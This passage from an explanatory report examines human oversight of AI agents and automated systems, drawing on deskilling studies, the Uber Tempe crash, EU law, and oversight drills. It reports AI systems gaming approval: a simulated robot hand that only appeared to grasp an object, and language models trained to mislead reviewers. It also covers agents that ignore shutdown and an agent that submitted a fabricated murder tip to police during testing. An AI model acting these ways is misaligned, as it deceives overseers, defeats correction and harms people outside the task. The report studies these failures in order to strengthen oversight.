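An agent gains little by waiting for approval from someone who approves almost everything. Suppose the person never refuses a good action but stops only 13.6% of bad ones, the testers' catch rate in Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts. For the agent with 60% confidence, waiting is then worth about 2.5, compared with 2 for acting, so a one-point penalty for the delay would make acting the better choice.

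Letting a machine overrule someone who seems more likely to be wrong is risky because the machine's confidence may be unjustified. The agents that audited patient records made many errors even when they were most confident, and an overconfident agent in the off-switch game would ignore people when it most needed correcting. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) describes how a machine may also treat a shutdown command as uninformative and carry on if programmers leave the person's real preferences out of the possibilities it considers.

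The game also models an ideal decision-maker. Developers don't generally build language-model agents around an explicit calculation like this one, so the game doesn't predict whether a particular agent will accept being stopped. It does show why making an agent more capable or more confident won't necessarily make it easier to correct.

### How training on approval can reward looking right

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person's approval is evidence about what the person wants. In training based on comparisons or ratings, the reward depends directly on approval, so the learner can get more reward by seeming to do well. In a simple example OpenAI described in 2017, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

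The same thing can happen with written answers. The table uses invented numbers for a reviewer who checks 100 answers from each of two models.

| Model | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 80% accurate | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 81 |
| Polished, 75% accurate | 74 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 89 |

Training that counts approvals would favour the polished model, even though it makes more errors and the reviewer misses three times as many. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Training on human approval made a model better at convincing people, who had only a few minutes for each answer, that it was right, but not better at the tasks.

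*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that training agents on human approvals could create a feedback loop. Tired overseers approve plans quickly. If developers treat those approvals as signs of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. These make careful review even less likely, so the next approvals are less informative still. An agent could also learn which failures people tend to miss.

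Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and don't measure it in a deployed agent. Developers can weaken the loop by comparing approvals with independent evidence, such as tests or later audits. They also increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which reduces the influence of tired reviewers but gives people fewer chances to correct what the models learn.

### Doctors who used AI on some days

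The feedback loop would do more damage if using AI also made people worse at judging its work. The best-known evidence for this possible effect comes from colonoscopy. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The software switched the tool on or off according to the date, so the doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

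In the three months before the AI tool arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4%). The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

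The fall could have other explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have hurried more or seen patients with fewer adenomas. The study has no data on how long they spent looking. The fall was largest at the centre with the highest starting rate, which may have been unusually high by chance and then returned to normal. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

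Doctors using the AI tool found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although chance could explain the difference. If the doctors had only become worse at working alone, their rate with AI should have been at least as high as the earlier one. A real drop would mean that either something else had changed or the doctors had also become less careful when the tool was on.

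In a later trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and found no lasting loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). They counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

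| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse once the AI was gone, so the doctors showed no measurable harm or lasting learning from using it.

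Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The decline may therefore be a habit that disappears once doctors stop using AI. If so, it would still be a problem for a hospital that keeps the tool and expects doctors to notice what it misses.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a modest loss, since some inexperienced doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. They also gained experience over about a year and a half, which could have hidden a decline. The same problem affects *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), which followed one centre for three years and found that detection without AI did not fall.

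### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

The colonoscopy studies mostly concern skills that doctors already had. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI keeps people from acquiring new skills. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of the participants had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

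The group with AI averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.010). They weren't significantly faster, although they all finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. Writing questions for the assistant took up much of the time that some of them could have saved.

The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a person most needs to supervise a coding agent. People without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people with AI) and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how the library worked.

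Results varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
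| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so more curious or capable people may have chosen the better methods. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, which suggests that learning depends on thinking about the code rather than spending extra time on it.

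The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one library. The participants received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn than someone who would need the library at work. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents require even less from the user, but didn't test one.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. They asked more often when help was easy to get, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available. People who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask, so this doesn't prove that the help caused the difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI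 improves people's immediate performance but either doesn't change or reduces their later ability to work without it. It adds that the results vary widely with the design of the interaction.

### What engineers notice about themselves

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude, so most still needed to check what it did.

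Some engineers worried that they were losing the ability to check Claude's work, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". One explained that someone who tracks down a difficult fault by hand also reads a lot of unrelated code, and so learns how the whole system works. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the engineer no longer learns this. A security engineer described a proposal from Claude that was clever but dangerous in a way that only an experienced person would recognise.

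Others were less concerned. One said Claude had sped up their learning in some areas. Another admitted to losing skills but expected to regain them if needed. Several compared the change to earlier moves towards higher-level programming languages, which freed most programmers from managing a computer's memory. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because an engineer who can't follow an agent's code has no independent way to judge whether the agent is right.

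Engineers also used Claude to work outside their own fields. One who normally worked on servers built a complex user interface they said they could not have built alone. Work like this can't erode a skill the person never had, but it makes them responsible for something they may not be able to check.

The survey measured people's impressions, not their skills. The answers weren't anonymous, the participants worked for the company that makes Claude, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Company records of AI use don't measure skills either, since they show how much work people do with AI but not what they could do without it.

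### Does overseeing AI wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine these concerns into a broader argument, which they summarise as "Oversight degrades the overseer." They apply Bainbridge's argument about factories to AI agents, saying that overseers lose practice and pay less attention as agents do more of the work. Training agents on the resulting careless approvals could also make them harder to oversee.

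Some parts of this argument have better support than others. People's attention declines when they monitor something for a long time, and Shen and Tamkin's experiment is good evidence that delegating a task can stop people from learning it. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker, because the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results. The central claim is that people who supervise agents for months become worse at catching the agents' mistakes, but none of these studies tested it.

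One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages to read, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Norwegian trial gives the objection some support, because unaided performance was about the same after AI as before. But an overseer who has to take over in an emergency can't spend a few months working without AI first.

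Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better logs and explanations will solve the problem, but they argue that no display can make up for an overseer who is exhausted or doesn't understand the work. They answer a third objection, that well-aligned agents won't need human overseers, by arguing that such agents don't yet exist and that people will still want conflicting things from them. Even an agent that shared its user's goals could misread an instruction, as some of Claude Code's mistakes showed.

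### Whether practice and design preserve skill

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both developers and the organisations that use agents. Developers would build agents that engage people while they work, for example by asking users to record their own view first, by grouping related actions into one review, or by asking users before an important approval what evidence would change their mind. Organisations would schedule breaks and rotations, have people regularly do the work without AI, and ensure that those who approve an agent's work do not benefit from approving it.

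Breaks can restore attention, as Mackworth found, but they don't teach anyone to recognise a bad database query. Regular unaided work is the obvious way to maintain that skill, and some of Anthropic's engineers already work without Claude on some problems they know it could solve. But the Polish doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the tool arrived. If AI did cause their detection rate to fall, mixing assisted and unassisted work wasn't enough to prevent it. Unaided practice may work better if people find out afterwards what they missed. Doctors who overlook an adenoma usually don't find out.

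The best clue about how people can learn something new while using AI is the difference between the programmers who asked for explanations and those who only asked for code. An interface could encourage asking for explanations, and Claude Code and ChatGPT both offer learning modes. To find out whether such a mode works, researchers would have to assign people to it at random and test them later without AI. Users may resist it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance.

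*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) suggests that people's reasons for practising matter too. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed a stronger AI-related pattern improved more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to teams for major contests. Such contests ban AI, so people preparing for them have a reason to learn from it rather than use it to replace practice. The contests may also select people who already practise well. An organisation could create a similar incentive by requiring overseers to pass a periodic test without AI.

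Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that reviewers are becoming less careful, such as shorter review times with no change in the approval rate. These signs are ambiguous, because reviewers might be getting faster as they learn. Managers could also misuse the data to judge employees' performance, and reviewers who know they are being timed might leave the window open longer. Planted errors give more direct evidence of whether reviewers are checking carefully.

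People are unlikely to detect a gradual decline in their own performance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, a doctor would need to compare about 800 unaided colonoscopies from before the tool arrived with 800 from after. The doctors in the study averaged fewer than 45 in each period.

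## Time, authority and legal duty to intervene

An overseer who spots a problem also needs enough time to act, a working control, permission to use it and no penalty for doing so.

These requirements affect one another. Suppose an AI agent starts deleting a company's customer records and will finish in ten minutes. The engineer on call sees the alert after four minutes, needs three more to understand it, spends five reaching the manager who can authorise a shutdown, and takes one to stop the agent. The response takes 13 minutes, by which time all the records are gone. If the engineer could stop the agent without asking, the response would take eight minutes and save some of the records.

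People who are formally allowed to overrule a system may not do so if they fear the consequences. Job centres in Poland used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could overrule the software but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019). The reported reasons included a lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors, though the low rate could also mean that the software was usually right.

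### How long drivers need to take over

The best measurements of response time come from research on partly automated cars, in which a driver has to take the wheel when the automation reaches its limits. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. They were faster in urgent situations and when they had already been through a takeover in the experiment.

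An average takeover time does not show how long the slowest drivers need. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulator at 113 km/h and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Eriksson and Stanton recommend designing for the whole range of drivers instead of the typical one.

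Drivers also need time to regain full control after taking over from an automated car. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers with less warning decided faster but generally made worse decisions. Merat, Jamson and colleagues found in *Transition to manual* (2014) that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

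Most of this research used simulators, where people know that something is likely to happen and that nobody can get hurt. Supervising an AI agent also differs from driving because the supervisor may have to read a log to find out what is going on, while a driver can look up and see the road. People in the Magentic-UI study took about four minutes to catch an error, even though reviewing the agent's work was their only task. A supervisor who gets a few seconds' warning can press a stop button, but probably can't judge whether stopping is right.

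### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

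| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| The next four seconds | It changes the classification several times, and each change discards the record of her movement |
| 1.2 seconds before | It predicts a collision and starts a one-second delay before acting |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
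| 0.02 seconds before | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |
| Less than a second after impact | Vasquez brakes |

The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than four metres from Herzberg, which was too late for any driver to use it. The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour when the software first detected her, and at that speed it would cover 110 metres in the 5.6 seconds before impact. A driver alerted then, who took 2.7 seconds to react, would have had almost 60 metres left to stop, and hard braking on a dry road takes about 30.

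An alarm for every object the software failed to classify would have sounded constantly. Uber had added the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms, and it expected the person in the car to handle emergencies in the meantime. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the accident with its system switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

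Even without an alarm, Vasquez could have prevented the death by watching the road. The NTSB found that she had spent much of the trip looking down at her phone, and named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequately assessing safety risks, supervising its operators poorly and failing to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. Months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Its managers could check video of the remaining operator but rarely did.

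Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A crumple zone protects the people in the car, but blaming the operator protects the system and the company behind it. People readily assume that the operator, as the person nearest the accident, was in control.

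One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A control room light went off when the system sent the valve a command to close, even if the valve stayed open, so operators believed it was shut. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, but they'd had little practice flying the aircraft in those conditions.

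The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea only partly. Elish describes people who are blamed despite having limited control, but Vasquez had a working brake and several seconds in which an attentive driver could have used it. She was responsible for looking away. But Uber had designed a job that required one person to stay alert for hours while almost nothing happened, which decades of vigilance research had shown people do badly. A more conscientious operator would have reduced the risk, but the job still would not have been a reliable safeguard.

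Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm they cannot prevent creates an illusion of control. This is unfair to the overseer. It is also dangerous, because an organisation that believes a person will catch its system's mistakes has less reason to fix them. If an investigation only punishes the overseer, the next one will be no more able to prevent harm.

### A false murder tip

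Overseers can also have plenty of time and still fail to notice anything. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the page had none.

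Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later (Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026)). It told the police on 7 October (CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026)). The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not known about the tip until then because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026)).

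Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. In this case, that was because a spam filter stopped the tip, not because of Anthropic's oversight. If detectives had received it, they could have spent ten weeks on a false lead.

*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company turned off live internet access for its internal tests after discovering the tip. US officials then said that AI companies had to notify the people affected by such incidents. Turning off access was a working control, but it can't recall a form that someone else has already received. Reading the logs every week would have limited the delay in finding the tip to about seven days, but would not have stopped Claude from sending it.

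Preventing the form submissions would have required software that blocked them or held them until a person approved them. The instructions instead relied on the model to classify which actions were destructive. Uber's operator needed an earlier warning, while Anthropic needed to restrict the agent before the test began and have someone check what it had done.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the most detailed general rules on human oversight of AI. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" systems (usually the companies that develop them) must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. High-risk systems include many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable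 misuse.

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
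- remain aware of the possibility of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The requirement for a safe state matters because stopping can cause harm. A car that switches off on a motorway isn't safe, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

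Article 14 is weaker on automation bias. It requires a design that lets overseers remain aware of the bias, but sets no limit on how often they may accept wrong output. Awareness may not help much, since developers who knew about incidents involving AI agents were no more careful with approval prompts than those who didn't.

A provider can't give overseers time or authority inside another company, so a separate article covers the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must also suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The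 article doesn't expressly protect an overseer whose decision to stop the system turns out to be mistaken, though an employer that punished overseers for stopping it would struggle to show that they had real authority.

### The two-person check

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

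The second person's check adds little if the same features of a blurred photograph mislead both people. The second person should at least decide without seeing the first person's answer. According to the Act's introductory text, having the system log the two checks automatically could be enough, but such a log can't show whether either person looked carefully.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

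### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation left the text of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged.

| High-risk system | Example | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Use listed in Annex III of the Act | Software that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
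| Product, or safety component of one, under the laws in Annex I | A medical device that needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | Software a government already uses to assess benefit claims | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The hospital's head-scan tool would normally belong in the second row. Other systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of an existing model, so a company could keep selling an unchanged system for years without meeting Article 14.

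The 2026 amendments also let the European Commission limit some requirements, potentially including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws give at least equal protection. They softened the general duty to train staff about AI, so organisations now have to support their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Designated overseers of high-risk systems will still need the competence that Article 26 requires.

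Many of the ways people supervise AI agents fall outside these rules. For example, writing ordinary software isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 generally doesn't apply to a coding agent's approval prompts.

### Human intervention under data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's automatic refusal of a loan is the standard example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

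Under European regulators' 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making, companies cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The guidelines require oversight to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a company even if a person at another company makes the final decision. This depends on how much the score influences the decision in practice, which an organisation can estimate by checking how often decisions depart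 from the score.

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, those changes were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments became law.

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but has since relaxed it. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

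Reviewing only disputed decisions makes better use of reviewers' time if most decisions are right. But it relies on the person affected to notice the error. Someone whose loan application fails may not know that the software confused them with somebody else, and people with little time or money may not complain. A reviewer who sees only complaints also can't tell whether the software treats one group worse than another. The UK system therefore needs regular audits of undisputed decisions.

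### Does required oversight legitimise flawed systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that laws like these can do harm. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule an algorithm, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

His argument has two steps. The first is the empirical claim that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them. They tend to follow bad advice, and they overrule good advice in ways that can introduce new errors and biases. Telling them to use their judgment, or explaining the algorithm to them, doesn't reliably help.

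If an algorithm is too inaccurate or unfair to use by itself, a government can promise that an official will check it. The promise makes the algorithm politically acceptable without making it more accurate or fair. When the algorithm causes harm, the government and the company that built it can blame the official, who becomes a "moral crumple zone". Lawmakers who require human oversight may therefore allow systems they would otherwise have rejected.

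If officials did catch most of an algorithm's errors, their presence would be a good reason to find it more acceptable. Oversight sometimes works. The law students who reviewed debt cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, while Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands. A law that only required "human oversight" could treat both arrangements as adequate.

One reply is therefore to make the duty depend on evidence that oversight works, and Green proposes something close to this. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review that case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Johann Laux, 2023) similarly suggests designing oversight to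 assume that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, with safeguards such as collective decisions and periodic renewal of their mandates.

Evidence requirements also have weaknesses. An agency could test its overseers on easy cases, or while they were fresh and knew they were being tested. A good result would go out of date when the system, the staff or the workload changed. A test also covers only the errors its designers thought to include. Still, a weak test can reveal that nobody catches even obvious errors, which a rule that only requires somebody to be present can't do.

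There is also a case for keeping a person involved even where the evidence is poor. People who want to challenge a decision may need someone who can listen to them and change it, even if that person would not have spotted the mistake unprompted. This justifies a right of appeal, but it doesn't justify claiming that the overseer makes the algorithm safe.

### Professionals and discriminatory recommendations

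The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct discrimination, one of the main risks that Article 14 is meant to reduce. *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some received recommendations from a generic system that discriminated, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

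The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system. Changing the AI therefore did more for fairness than having a professional check it, although the professionals' own biases still affected the final decisions.

Equal rates of acceptance don't prove that the professionals ignored the content of the recommendations. The two systems could make the same recommendations about many candidates. A discriminatory recommendation can also look reasonable on its own, because the better-qualified applicant is sometimes a man. Discrimination may show up only across many decisions, so an individual reviewer may be the wrong person to look for it.

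In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation. Oversight can therefore fail because overseers have other priorities, as well as because they miss unfair recommendations. A bank employee who expects managers to care mainly about profit has little reason to overrule an unfair recommendation, even with full authority to do so. The interviewees were volunteers from the experiment and may not have been typical.

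The experiment is strong evidence against assuming that experienced staff will correct a biased system just because the law gives them the power to. It doesn't show that oversight can never reduce discrimination, since the professionals had no team of auditors and no running statistics on the system's decisions.

### Showing that overseers can act

A job description and a stop button are not enough to show that an organisation's overseers can intervene. Gaube and colleagues provide an initial template for documenting who oversees a system and how. The table lists the records and tests that seem necessary for each step between a problem and its prevention.

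| What must hold | What to document | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers notice the problem | What they see, how often they look, and which harms are visible only in aggregate | Plant errors in ordinary work, and compare outcomes between groups |
| They have enough time | How quickly each kind of harm develops | Run unannounced drills and time them from the first sign to a safe stop |
| The control works | What it stops, what keeps running and what nobody can undo | Use it on a realistic copy of the system at full load |
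| They have permission | Who can stop what on each shift without asking | Hold a drill at night when no manager is available |
| They face no penalty | Targets, bonuses and the rule for mistaken stops | Check what happened to people who stopped the system needlessly |

The slowest drills matter more than the average. Suppose an organisation runs 20 drills for a harm that takes ten minutes to develop. Seventeen take three minutes each, and the other three take 15 minutes each. The average is 4.8 minutes, well under ten, but the overseers would have been too late in those three drills. The three slow drills may also have a common cause, such as a shift on which nobody had the right password.

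The drills should include false alarms. If overseers stop a system that was working properly, and their manager complains about the lost output, they will learn that they are allowed to stop it only when they are right. An organisation can set a budget for needless stops in advance.

Slow failures need a different measure, the time between an agent's action and somebody noticing it. For the Philadelphia tip, that was 72 days. An organisation can test this by planting a harmless but forbidden action in an agent's logs and timing how long people take to notice it. It also has to keep those logs, and the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That would have been long enough to find the tip.

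Somebody other than the team that runs the system should choose the test cases and see the results, since that team has the most to lose from a failure. The organisation should repeat the tests after any major change to the model, the staff or the number of agents each person supervises. It also has to decide beforehand what it will do if the overseers fail. It could slow the system down, block its riskiest actions or add staff. If none of these gives people a realistic chance to intervene, it shouldn't count the overseers as a safeguard when deciding whether the system is safe to use.
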